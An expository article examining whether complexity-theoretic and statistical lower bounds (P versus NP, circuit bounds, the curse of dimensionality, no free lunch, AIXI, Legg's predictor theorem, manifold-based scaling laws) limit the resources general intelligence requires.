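# Do computational complexity bounds limit the resources general intelligence requires?

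## The question and the complexity theory it needs

Computational complexity theory studies how much time, memory or other resources a computer needs to solve a problem, and how that need grows as the problem gets larger. For some problems, adding a few dozen variables increases the running time of the obvious method from days to longer than the age of the universe.

Critics of strong claims about AI have based an argument on such problems. In its simplest form, the argument is that intelligence requires solving hard problems, and hard problems need resources that grow exponentially with their size, so general intelligence, meaning competence across most of the tasks humans can do, needs more computation than anyone can have. A reader commenting on *10 quick takes about AGI*, a post on the LessWrong forum, offers a milder version, proposing combinatorial explosion as "a possible soft limit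 to the power of intelligence". The reader grants that clever planning prunes the search, but expects intelligence to ultimately consist of trying possibilities, as evolution does.

The conclusion can be about any of four quantities. The first is the computation needed to train a system, which its makers perform once, while adjusting the system's internal numbers. The second is the computation needed to run it, which is repeated for every answer. The third is the data a learner needs, where the usual worry is the curse of dimensionality, meaning that the number of examples needed to cover a space grows exponentially with the number of variables. The fourth is the computation an AI takeover would require, that is, whatever AI systems would have to work out to gain lasting control over humanity's future against human opposition. A proof about one of these need not apply to the others, just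 as the years of labour it took to compile a table of logarithms don't determine how long it takes to consult one.

### How cost grows with size

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) offers a convenient example. There are n switches, each either on or off, and a list of rules, each involving at most three switches. A typical rule is met if switch 4 is on, switch 7 is off, or switch 9 is on. The problem is to find a setting of all the switches that obeys every rule. Computer scientists call it 3-SAT, short for satisfiability with three variables per rule. The obvious method is to try all 2ⁿ settings, a number that doubles with each extra switch. By contrast, looking once at every ordered pair of switches takes about n² steps.

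| n | n² | 2ⁿ | Time for 2ⁿ steps at a billion per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 | a millionth of a second |
| 50 | 2,500 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 100 | 10,000 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

Faster hardware barely helps with the third column. A computer a thousand times faster can handle only ten more switches in the same time, because 2¹⁰ is about a thousand.

Complexity theorists therefore mainly distinguish running times that grow as a fixed power of the input size (n², n³, even n¹⁰) from running times that outgrow every such power. They call the first kind polynomial, and they call a problem intractable if no polynomial-time method solves it.

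### The classes

P is the class of yes/no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems where a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not it can find one that fast. 3-SAT belongs to NP because a computer can go through the list of rules and check that a given setting of the switches obeys them all. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would give a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP. 3-SAT is NP-hard, and so are thousands of problems in scheduling, routing and design. Researchers believe, but have not proved, that NP-hard problems need more than polynomial time.

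PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A typical example is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a board game that must end within a polynomial number of moves. EXPTIME contains the problems solvable in exponential time, roughly 2 raised to some power of the input's length. PSPACE contains NP because a computer can try the candidate solutions to an NP problem one at a time, reusing the same memory. EXPTIME contains PSPACE because a computer with polynomial memory can pass through only exponentially many states before it starts repeating itself.

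All of this concerns the worst case, the hardest input of a given size, and particular inputs can be much easier. Suppose the hundred switches fall into two groups of fifty, and every rule mentions switches from only one group. Then a computer can search the groups separately, trying 2 × 2⁵⁰ settings instead of 2¹⁰⁰, about 560 trillion times fewer. Dias and Lima note that hard puzzles typically do not split like this, and in a random puzzle the rules link the switches tightly together. Average-case complexity studies how hard a problem is on typical inputs, drawn at random in some stated way. A problem's average-case difficulty can differ from its worst-case difficulty, in theory or in practice. Cryptography depends on average-case difficulty, because a cipher is useless if only a few of its keys are hard to find. Even a proof that P and NP differ would not, by itself, show that problems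 hard on average exist.

Difficulty also depends on whether the task demands an exact answer. If a coin toss sets every switch, a rule about three different switches fails only when all three land the wrong way, which happens one time in eight, so on average the coin tosses satisfy 87.5 per cent of such rules. Johan Håstad proved in the late 1990s that guaranteeing any fixed fraction above that, such as 88 per cent, is NP-hard, even for puzzles in which some setting satisfies every rule. For some other problems, fast algorithms can get within one per cent of the best answer.

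An upper bound comes from giving a method that solves the problem. For example, trying every setting shows that about 2ⁿ steps are enough for 3-SAT. A lower bound is a proof that every method of a stated kind needs at least a certain amount of time, memory or data. Lower bounds are much harder to get because the proof has to rule out methods that nobody has thought of yet. People who say a problem "takes exponential time" are usually describing the best known upper bound.

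### What a lower bound on intelligence would have to contain

The argument from hard problems requires a lower bound for a formal task, one with a precise set of inputs and a rule for which outputs are correct. It also requires some reason to think that a generally intelligent system must succeed on every input.

Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, attempt this for one ability, the discovery of mathematical proofs. They consider the task of deciding whether a given sentence follows from a fixed set of axioms, such as those of standard set theory. Logicians have known since the 1930s that no algorithm can do this correctly for every sentence. Dean and Naibo add the premise that the formal difficulty of this task accurately measures the difficulty of settling open questions in practice, and they conclude that settling open questions will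 stay inherently difficult for any computer. Their conclusion depends mostly on this premise, which is open to doubt because an algorithm that cannot decide every sentence may still decide a great many. Mathematicians cannot decide every sentence either, and Dean and Naibo accept that the task is hard for computers for essentially the same reason that it is hard for people. So even if the argument works, it does not establish a limit on machines that people do not also face.

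The proof would also have to cover every method open to the system, including randomness, learned rules of thumb and knowledge stored in advance. *10 quick takes about AGI* argues that complexity results mostly concern solvers that must handle every instance of a problem, whereas a person or an AI facing one instance can exploit some regularity in it, settle for an approximation, or find a way to do without the answer. An average-case lower bound would cover typical instances too, so the post goes too far in concluding that complexity theory has nothing practical to offer on the limits of AI. But it does identify a step missing from most versions of the argument.

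A useful bound also requires identifying the input size at which the resources needed become prohibitive, and showing that general intelligence requires inputs of that size. "Exponential" describes only how resource use grows as inputs get arbitrarily large. An algorithm that takes 2 to the power n/1000 steps is exponential, but it needs only about a thousand steps at n = 10,000. The human brain is a general intelligence, so the minimum resources required can't be more than the brain uses.

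### How little is proved

Nobody has proved that P and NP differ. Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory's 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) reports that most researchers suspect the hard-looking problems are hard, and quotes Michael Sipser of MIT, who worked on the question for years, as saying "There's no road map." The suspicion is well supported, and Aaronson's *The Scientific Case for P≠NP* defends it against the charge that it is fashionable dogma. Every claim of the form "this task is NP-hard, so no fast method exists" still depends on this unproven conjecture.

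Boolean circuits show most clearly how weak the proven results are. A Boolean circuit is a fixed arrangement of simple logic gates, such as AND, OR and NOT, and its size is the number of gates. The designer may build a different circuit for each input length, and the effort of designing it isn't counted. Circuits are therefore a fair model of running a trained neural network, since the training is done beforehand. A large enough lower bound on the size of circuits for 3-SAT would prove that P and NP differ.

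Claude Shannon showed in 1949 that almost every function of n bits needs a circuit of about 2ⁿ/n gates, because there are far more functions than small circuits. This counting argument does not identify any particular hard function. For a specific function in P, Li and Yang proved a lower bound of 3.1n gates in 2022. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2026) gives the record as 3.5n, from a 2026 preprint by Mishra and Santhanam. *A $(17/7-o(1))n$ Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (2026) gives a bound of about 2.4n for 3-SAT, and its reference list includes a claim of nearly 4n. With 100 input bits, the proved minimum for a specific function is therefore a few hundred gates, while a typical function needs about 10²⁸.

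Most of these records come from gate elimination, a method explained in *Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds* (2026). Fixing one input bit to a constant makes some gates redundant. If this always removes at least c gates and leaves the same function on one bit fewer, then repeating the step shows that a circuit with n input bits has at least about c times n gates. According to *A Variant of the VC-dimension with Applications to Depth-3 Circuits* (2021), the kind of argument that first raised the record above 3n cannot prove a bound of even 5n. Moving to harder problems does not help much, since researchers have not managed to rule out polynomial-size circuits even for NEXP, the exponential-time version of NP (*Oblivious Complexity Classes Revisited*, 2025).

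Because proofs are scarce, researchers work from assumptions, and one of the most heavily used was challenged in October 2026. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, holds that 3-SAT with n switches needs time 2 to the power δn for some fixed δ above zero, so a fixed fraction of the switches always has to be searched exhaustively. OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof, written by an AI model, that a slightly faster method exists. Its exponent is about n·log log n/√log n, which eventually falls below every fixed fraction of n. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* reported that Impagliazzo and Paturi were helping to organise an independent review. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, already treat the hypothesis as false. They use a weaker one from 1990, which rules out only running times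 like 2 to the power n^0.99, and show that many results built on the stronger assumption survive with slightly smaller exponents.

The new method does not yet help anyone solve an actual puzzle. Dias and Lima traced the constants in OpenAI's proof and found that, for puzzles with at most a few rules per switch, the guaranteed running time beats trying every setting only when the number of switches and rules has more than a billion binary digits. The number of atoms in the observable universe has about 266 binary digits. This is the reverse of the problem with lower bounds. A result about long-run growth can be correct and important but have no bearing on inputs of the sizes people encounter.

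A stronger kind of lower bound may have been proved a month later. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published independent proofs of Valiant's conjecture on 23 November 2026. The conjecture is the counterpart of P versus NP for computations made of additions and multiplications. It concerns the permanent, a sum of products that resembles the determinant of a matrix but seems far harder to calculate. If the proofs hold, no circuit of additions and multiplications computes the permanent in a polynomial number of steps. Software has checked the logic, but NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes Anthropic's caution that "No human mathematician has checked the proof."

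The result would still leave P versus NP open, since an ordinary program can do things with bits that such a circuit cannot. It would also challenge Dean and Naibo's 2024 view that AI methods had settled only logically simple statements, which a single finite example can confirm, because Valiant's conjecture cannot be confirmed that way.

Some problems provably need long computation, with no assumptions required. In 1965, Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the time hierarchy theorem, which states that a large enough increase in time always lets computers solve problems they could not solve before. The proof constructs a problem that no fast program can solve. The input is the text of a program, n characters long. The correct answer is no if that program, run on its own text, stops within 2ⁿ steps and answers yes. Otherwise, the correct answer is yes. A computer can find the correct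 answer in a little more than 2ⁿ steps by running the program.

Suppose a program gave the same answers in polynomial time. We could pad its text with idle characters until the text was long enough for the program to finish within 2ⁿ steps, and then run the program on it. By construction, the correct answer would be the opposite of the program's, so no such program can exist.

It follows that P is strictly smaller than EXPTIME, so at least two neighboring classes in the chain from P through NP and PSPACE to EXPTIME must differ, though nobody has proved which. The theorem also applies to some natural problems. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that chess on an n-by-n board, with no limit on the length of play, is as hard as anything in EXPTIME, so no polynomial-time method can play it perfectly on boards of every size. Their proof requires boards of unbounded size, so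 it sets no lower limit on the computation needed to play perfectly on an ordinary 8-by-8 board, let alone to beat a human opponent.

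## What exhaustive methods cost

Lower bounds are much easier to prove when the scarce resource is information rather than computing time. If a method can learn about an unknown function only by measuring it, it must give the same answer for any two functions that agree at every point it measured. This leads to exponential lower bounds that hold whether or not P and NP differ, including the best-known examples of the curse of dimensionality.

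### Bellman's grid

In the 1950s, the American mathematician Richard Bellman studied how to choose the best values for many quantities at once. The obvious method is to lay a grid over the possibilities and try every cell. If each quantity has 10 possible values, two quantities give 100 cells and twenty give 10²⁰. A computer checking a billion cells per second would take about 3,200 years to check them all. Bellman coined the phrase "curse of dimensionality" for this growth in the number of cells.

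That figure is what one method needs, so it is only an upper bound. A lower bound requires an assumption about the function being minimised. Suppose each of the 20 variables ranges from 0 to 1, and we know only that the function's value changes by no more than the distance moved, where distance is the largest change in any single variable. One such function is flat everywhere, and another is flat except for a dip 0.05 deep that fits inside one cell of the grid. A method that skips that cell gets the same measurements from both functions, so it cannot guarantee finding the lowest value to within 0.02. Since the dip could be in any cell, every method with this guarantee needs at least 10²⁰ measurements. Picking cells at random barely helps, because a search that has covered half of them still has an even chance of having missed the dip.

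Bellman used the grid to argue for his own method, dynamic programming, which avoids some of the computation. A warehouse manager who places an order every week for 20 weeks, choosing each time among 10 order sizes, has 10²⁰ possible plans. But the past affects the future only through the current stock, which might be anything from 0 to 999 items. So the manager can start with the last week, work out the best order for each of the 1,000 stock levels, then use those results to do the same for the week before, and so on back to the first week. If demand is known in advance, this takes 20 × 1,000 × 10 = 200,000 calculations.

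If the warehouse holds 20 products, each at one of 10 stock levels, there are 10²⁰ combinations, and the manager's table needs an entry for every one. Dynamic programming removes the exponential dependence on the number of decisions, but not on the number of variables that describe the situation.

### Learning an unknown function from examples

The same count of cells limits a learner who works from examples. Suppose each example consists of d measurements of a patient and one noisy outcome, such as the patient's blood pressure a year later, and the learner wants to predict the average outcome from the measurements. Let s be the smoothness of the function that relates the measurements to the average outcome, which is roughly the number of times one can differentiate it. Charles Stone's *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression* (1982) shows that, for the class of all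 functions with smoothness s in d variables, the best squared error any method can guarantee falls in proportion to n^(−2s/(2s+d)), where n is the number of examples.

A rough calculation for s = 1 shows where the exponent comes from. A simple method divides the range of each variable into intervals of width h, which makes 1/hᵈ cells, and predicts the outcome in each cell by averaging the examples in it. Each cell contains about nhᵈ examples, so the noise contributes a squared error of about 1/(nhᵈ). The function can also vary by about h across a cell, which adds about h² to the squared error. Narrower cells reduce this variation but leave fewer examples to average out the noise. The two errors balance when h^(d+2) = 1/n, and the squared error is then about n^(−2/(2+d)). Stone proved that no method has a better rate across the whole class.

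| Smoothness s | Variables d | Squared error falls as | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | n^(−2/3) | 2.8 times as much |
| 1 | 10 | n^(−1/6) | 64 times as much |
| 1 | 100 | n^(−1/51) | 2⁵¹, or about 2.3 quadrillion, times as much |
| 50 | 100 | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as much |

With 100 measurements per patient and s = 1, a researcher who has a thousand patients would need about two billion billion to halve the squared error. The rate depends heavily on the class of functions, and the last row shows that very smooth functions of 100 variables have quite a good one. Functions with other kinds of structure, such as dependence on only a few of the variables, also avoid the bad rate. However, the table leaves out a constant multiplier, which can itself grow quickly with the number of variables, so a good rate doesn't guarantee good accuracy at a realistic n.

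### Planning with continuous states and actions

In planning, the unknown function includes the effects of actions. In *The Complexity of Dynamic Programming*, Chow and Tsitsiklis (1989) considered a system whose state is k numbers and a controller whose action is m numbers, each between 0 and 1. At every step, the system incurs a cost and moves to a random new state. The cost and the probabilities of the possible new states depend on the current state and action. Each step into the future multiplies a cost's weight by α, which is slightly below 1. The algorithm has to calculate the lowest achievable expected total cost from every starting state, to within ε.

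The algorithm may ask for the cost of any action in any state, and for the probability density of any particular move. Chow and Tsitsiklis proved that the number of questions must be at least a constant times

(1 / ((1 − α)² ε))^(2k+m)

The exponent is 2k + m because describing one move takes k numbers for where the system starts, m for the action and k for where it ends up. If the random moves quickly erase the influence of the starting state, (1 − α)² becomes 1 − α, but the exponent stays the same.

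Their proof resembles the argument about the dip. They start from a simple problem in which every move is equally likely, and divide the space of possible moves into small cells. An algorithm that makes too few queries leaves many cells unsampled. In those cells they slightly raise the probability of moving to low-cost states and lower the probability of moving to high-cost ones by the same amount. The algorithm's queries return the same results as before, so it gives the same answer to both problems. But the true costs differ by more than 2ε, so that answer must be off by more than ε for at least one of them. Earlier work had shown that a fine enough grid needs only a constant factor more queries than the bound, so no algorithm can do much better than a grid on this class of problems.

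A robot arm with seven joints has a state made up of seven angles and seven speeds (k = 14) and an action made up of seven motor forces (m = 7), so 2k + m is 35. Halving the tolerated error multiplies the bound by 2³⁵, or about 34 billion. Real robot arms still move fairly well. An engineer who knows the equations of motion doesn't have to query the effect of each action in each state separately, and the proof does not apply to anyone with that knowledge.

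The bound holds even if the algorithm only has to be accurate on average over starting states. But it applies to computing the values of states, and a controller can choose good actions without knowing all of those values. Chow and Tsitsiklis claimed in 1989 that the same bound covers finding near-optimal actions. In a 2007 erratum, they withdrew their argument for that claim but said it is probably true.

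### The assumption behind these bounds

In all three cases, a method counts as successful only if it works for every function in a very broad class. On Bellman's grid, for example, each of the 10²⁰ cells may or may not contain a dip, independently of the others, which alone gives 2 to the power 10²⁰ different functions within the limit on steepness. Identifying one of them takes 10²⁰ yes-or-no answers, and nearly all of them have no description much shorter than the complete list of cells with dips. As with Shannon's count of circuits, nearly all the functions responsible for the bound are ones that nobody could ever write down.

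Narrowing the class of functions can greatly reduce the number of measurements needed. If the function is convex, meaning that it curves upwards like a bowl and has no separate dips, the number needed to find its minimum grows only in proportion to the number of variables. Mathematicians have proved that this holds even in the worst case.

Accepting a small risk of error can greatly reduce the computation a problem requires. Suppose we want the average value of a function of 20 variables, and know only that it isn't too steep. Guaranteeing a given accuracy takes a number of measurements that grows exponentially with the number of variables. If we accept the risk, we can instead average the function's values at 10,000 random points. The typical error is then one per cent of the function's standard deviation, regardless of the number of variables.

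An argument from the curse of dimensionality to the resources intelligence requires therefore has to show that an intelligent system faces the broad class of problems and needs the strict guarantee, because the number of variables alone doesn't establish either.

### A table of every conversation

General intelligence means coping with a huge range of situations, so we can ask what resources it would take to prepare for each one separately. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that does this for conversation. It stores a sensible reply to everything a person might say at every stage of an hour's conversation, and it talks by looking up the reply. It would pass the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanging typed messages tries to tell a machine from a person. Block thought the machine would obviously not be intelligent, and concluded that behaviour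 alone cannot settle whether something is intelligent.

The table would be far too big to exist. Suppose only ten words could sensibly come next at each point. A judge who types 100 words then has 10¹⁰⁰ possible scripts, and the table needs replies for all of them. The observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Each additional word multiplies the table's size by ten, so its size grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, although finding the right entry takes very little time.

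The size of Block's table does not show how much computation conversation itself requires. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) compares the table to the multiplication tables that children memorise, which also use memory to save calculation. Multiplication, however, has a known alternative to storing every answer. A table covering all pairs of ten-digit numbers would have 10²⁰ entries, as many as Bellman's grid has cells, but a child who knows the single-digit table and long multiplication can get any of those answers with about a hundred single-digit multiplications and some addition. The table's size grows exponentially with the number of digits, while the work in long multiplication grows only as the square of that number.

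The computer scientist Hector Levesque made a similar point about adding up twenty ten-digit numbers. A book of all the answers would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, so anyone who reliably gets the sums right must be adding. Stuart Shieber, also a computer scientist, applied this reasoning to Turing's test, arguing that a machine small enough to fit in the universe cannot pass a long enough test using a lookup table. *The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition* (2015) argues that the human mind must also work in some other way, because people hold conversations and no such table could fit in their heads.

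In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Aaronson argues that no purely mathematical obstacle prevents a machine from passing a test of limited length, because a finite table would be enough. A sceptic about machine intelligence would therefore need to add a claim about resources. The sceptic can object that the table needs exponentially growing resources, but this counts against machines in general only if no machine can do substantially better than the table. Nobody has proved that, and the multiplication example shows that a table's size is poor evidence of the resources a task requires. Aaronson also concedes that human conversations have a limited length, which makes it unclear whether arguments about long-run growth apply to them at all.

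### No free lunch

A more ambitious idea of generality is the ability to learn anything. David Wolpert's no free lunch theorems (1996), which he and William Macready extended to optimisation in 1997, show that no learner literally has this ability.

Suppose three switches control a lamp in an unknown way, and a learner has seen what the lamp does in five of the eight possible settings. The lamp could behave in 2³ = 8 ways across the other three. For any one of those settings, the lamp is on in half of the eight ways and off in the other half. So whatever the learner predicts, it is right half the time on average if all eight ways count equally. This is true of a learner that predicts from the simplest rule consistent with the examples, and of one that finds that rule and predicts the opposite. More computation makes no difference, because under this equal weighting the examples contain no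 information about the unseen settings.

An average that counts every possible function equally is an odd standard. Thirty switches have about a billion settings, and the number of possible functions is 2 raised to that number. Fewer than one in a million of them has a description more than 20 bits shorter than the full list of its outputs. The average is therefore over functions with essentially no pattern, on which a person would also score 50 per cent.

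The theorems show that every successful learner depends on an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some explanations of its data over others that fit equally well. A learner that does well in a world with patterns must do badly in some possible world without them. The theorems don't establish whether a good bias is hard to find or takes a lot of resources to use.

### Hutter's universal agent

One could try to get around no free lunch with a very mild bias, such as a preference for simplicity, and otherwise rule nothing out. AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, takes this approach. It receives observations and rewards from an unknown environment and considers every program that could be producing its observations. It gives a program of l bits a weight of 2⁻ˡ, so that shorter programs count for more, and then takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

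AIXI cannot run on any computer. Hutter argues in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) that it could learn any learnable task, but he describes it as closer to a formal definition than to an algorithm. A computer can produce a series of guesses that eventually settle on AIXI's choice, but it cannot in general determine when they have settled.

Hutter therefore also defined AIXItl, a version that a computer could run in principle. It considers all programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps of computation per action. As he explains in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007), AIXItl chooses each action by running all these programs. Each program proposes an action and estimates the reward it will earn, and AIXItl follows the one with the highest estimate. A program could be selected only because its estimate was too high, so AIXItl first searches all proofs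 up to a chosen length and admits only programs that provably never overestimate their reward. It then performs at least as well as any program it admits.

There are about 2ˡ programs of up to l bits to run, each for up to t steps, so every action takes about t × 2ˡ steps. If l is only 100, enough for about a dozen characters of text, and each program takes a single step, then one action takes 40 trillion years on a machine doing a billion steps per second. Hutter's *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (2000) estimates that the initial search for proofs of up to L bits takes about another L² × 2ᴸ steps.

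The factor 2ˡ comes from not knowing which program to use. Hutter's other early paper, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), illustrates the guarantee with chess. If a brute-force chess program takes time t per move, the universal agent can outperform it in time t × 2ˡ. Someone who already has the chess program can run it in time t.

This is the computation required by one construction, AIXItl, which tries every program and makes no use of what the failures have in common. It does not establish a lower bound for general intelligence. Hutter doubted that any agent limited to time t could match all other agents limited to time t, but his doubt was about whether an agent could be the best at everything. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) proposed stronger constructions of the same type.

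### Legg's theorem on universal predictors

One kind of universality has a true lower bound. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, considered programs that read a sequence of zeros and ones and predict the next symbol. He counted a predictor as learning a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, however long that takes and however much computation it uses. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it, and the complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions.

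Legg proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of about n or more. The proof uses the same trick as the time hierarchy theorem. For any predictor, we can generate a sequence by running the predictor at each step and writing down the opposite of what it predicts, so that it is wrong about every symbol. The program that generates this sequence is the predictor with a short addition, so the sequence is barely more complex than the predictor. A predictor with complexity well below n therefore fails to learn some sequence of complexity n or less.

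Making the predictions random doesn't avoid the problem. The generator can estimate which symbol the predictor gives the lower probability and output that one, so the predictor does no better than a coin toss.

Legg took the result to mean that powerful prediction algorithms cannot be simple, and this is right for predictors that must learn every sequence of complexity up to n. But the limit this puts on resources is rather mild, because the required length grows in proportion to n, not exponentially. A predictor for all sequences of complexity up to a billion bits would have to be about a billion bits long, or 125 megabytes, which is smaller than many phone apps. By the same argument, a predictor that can learn every sequence that takes up to a given time per symbol to generate needs about that much time per symbol itself.

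Legg also showed that a predictor only slightly longer than n bits is enough, by describing one. But it runs all programs of up to n bits side by side and follows one that agrees with the sequence so far, so it needs exponential computation, as AIXItl does. His theorem does not show that this much computation is unavoidable.

A predictor that doesn't try to learn every sequence can be much simpler than the sequences it does learn. Legg gives the example of a program that always predicts zero, which learns any sequence made of a finite string followed by endless zeros, however complicated the string. Slightly better programs learn any repeating pattern, including patterns far more complex than the program itself. The sequences that defeat a given predictor are special, because Legg's method of producing one involves running a copy of that predictor. The weather could not produce a sequence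 this way, but an opponent who had a copy could, like a player in a guessing game who knows your strategy.

### Generality and the choice of tasks

If a system can't be good at everything, calling it general leaves open what it must be good at. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that the word has no definite meaning until this is specified. He defines artificial general intelligence only relative to a set of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a performance measure and a resource budget. An agent must satisfy nine conditions, including breadth and the ability to adapt and to transfer what it learned on some tasks to others. Breadth means having at least a set probability of performing above a set level on a randomly drawn task.

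An agent's average performance over a distribution of tasks is lowest when the distribution puts all its weight on the agent's worst task. A guarantee on average performance that holds for every distribution is therefore the same as a guarantee for every single task. This means that general intelligence defined without a distribution is the worst-case demand again, with "every task" in place of "every function in the class".

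Majumdar's stronger claims are less convincing. He argues that an agent can be general under one distribution of tasks and fail under another, but each of his two distributions contains only one task, which is hardly a test of generality. He also concludes that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can make an agent no longer count as general, but his proof requires a change larger than the failure rate the definition allows. Suppose the standard permits failure on 5 per cent of tasks, and an agent fails on 1 per cent. The agent will still meet the standard after any change that shifts less than four percentage points of probability. His proof that no agent can be robust against unrestricted changes to its tasks has a similar gap, because it works only if the definition of robustness permits no failures.

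Defining "general" requires a distribution of tasks, but it may not require a precise one. A system that succeeds at nearly everything people do for a living would count as general under any reasonable weighting of occupations, while a chess program would not. Majumdar objects that "human-level" is no better defined, because people differ and nobody has agreed on a list of tasks or a way to combine the scores. These problems make borderline systems hard to classify, but they don't affect clear cases like these two.

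He adds that human competence is itself adapted to a narrow range of tasks. This is correct, and it is a reason not to treat any of these theorems as a limit on machines that match people. A person cannot find one dip among 10²⁰ cells, guess the outputs of a function with no pattern, or outpredict an opponent who has a copy of her brain. The theorems rule out brute force on problems with more than a few dozen variables and competence at every definable task. Human intelligence involves neither, so a machine could match it without violating any of these bounds. How much computation the human range of tasks requires is still an open question, because even a restricted class of problems can require a lot of computation.

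## How structure in data removes the exponential cost

Stone's rates apply to a learner whose only assumption about the function is how smooth it is. Learning theory's main answer to the curse of dimensionality is that a learner can avoid needing exponentially many samples if its inductive bias matches some further structure in its data.

In the earlier example of a patient with 100 measurements, five underlying quantities, such as age and weight, might determine all of them. If the learner can exploit this, d in Stone's formula is 5 instead of 100. With s = 1, the squared error then falls as n^(−2/7), so halving it takes about 11 times as much data, compared with 2.3 quadrillion times as much without the structure.

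### Low intrinsic dimension

The intrinsic dimension of a data set is the number of variables needed to describe where the data lie. For example, a fixed camera above a billiard table with one ball on it might take pictures of a million pixels each, but the ball's two coordinates determine the whole picture. The possible pictures therefore form a two-dimensional surface, called a manifold, in a million-dimensional space. A learner that needs an example near every possible picture only has to cover that surface.

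*Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks* (Havrilla and Liao, 2024) proves a version of this for transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. It assumes that the data lie on a smooth manifold and that the function is not too jagged (s is at most 1). The squared error of the best-fitting transformer then falls at least as fast as Stone's rate, apart from logarithmic factors, where d is the intrinsic dimension. The number of recorded values enters the bound only as a multiplier, so doubling the number of pixels at most doubles the bound. *New Approximation Results and Optimal Estimation for Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (Tang, 2025) shows that fully connected networks, the plainest kind, also reach Stone's rate up to logarithmic factors and can do better when the data lie on a manifold.

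Whether this helps in practice depends on the intrinsic dimension of real data. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimates it for several standard image collections, based on how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. Doubling the radius of a circle on a flat sheet gives four times as many points inside it, and doubling the radius of a ball in d dimensions gives 2ᵈ times as many. The distances from each image to its nearest neighbours therefore give an estimate of d. The ranges below come from using between 3 and 20 neighbours, and the last column applies Stone's formula with s = 1.

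| Image collection | Values per image | Estimated intrinsic dimension | Data needed to halve the squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 7 to 13 | 23 to 181 times as much |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 3,072 | 13 to 26 | 181 to 16,000 times as much |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 150,528 | 26 to 43 | 16,000 to 5.9 million times as much |

To check the method, Pope and colleagues used an image generator that turns 128 input numbers into a picture of a dog. When they let only 10 of the inputs vary, the estimates of intrinsic dimension were about 10. They also trained networks to tell two breeds of dog apart in generated pictures. The networks needed more examples to reach a given accuracy when the number of varying inputs was raised from 16 to 128 and the picture size stayed the same. Enlarging the pictures without varying more inputs hardly changed the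 number of examples needed. Results on real photographs were less clear, and Pope and colleagues concluded that intrinsic dimension matters there but is not the only factor.

The last row of the table suggests the same. A factor of millions is far smaller than the 2 to the power 75,000 that 150,528 unstructured values would give, but nobody can collect millions of times more photographs. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) makes the same argument about ImageNet, whose effective dimension it puts at 50. Covering a space of 50 dimensions would take more than 10²⁰ images, and ImageNet has about ten million. Networks classify ImageNet well anyway, so they must be exploiting something besides low dimension.

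The estimates also depend on the method. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) used a different estimator, based on image-generating diffusion models, and got 97 dimensions for MNIST, or about 30 after shrinking the digits to 12 by 12 pixels. The best classifiers listed by Pope and colleagues get 99.84 per cent of MNIST digits right, which would be impossible if they had to cover a 97-dimensional space.

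### Scaling laws as a test

If learning amounts to covering a manifold, the manifold's dimension, d, should also determine how fast networks improve as they grow. In well-trained networks, the loss, a measure of error, falls roughly as N^(−α), where N is the number of parameters, or adjustable numbers, and α varies with the kind of data. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, predicted that α is about 4/d.

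Their argument resembles the rough calculation behind Stone's rate. Suppose a network divides the manifold into cells of width h and fits a linear function in each. There are about 1/hᵈ cells, so the number of parameters, N, must also be about 1/hᵈ. A linear fit to a smooth function has an error of about h², so the squared error is about h⁴, or N^(−4/d). Halving the cell width cuts the squared error sixteenfold but takes 2ᵈ times as many parameters. The network may improve faster if the function has some further simplicity, so the prediction is that α is at least about 4/d.

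Sharma and Kaplan first tested this on artificial tasks, training "student" networks of many sizes to imitate random "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 inputs. 4/α was very close to the dimension they measured inside the students. One teacher was the sum of two separate functions, one with three inputs and one with six. The measured dimension was about nine, but 4/α was about six, because a student can learn the two functions independently. Results on CIFAR-10 also fit the prediction.

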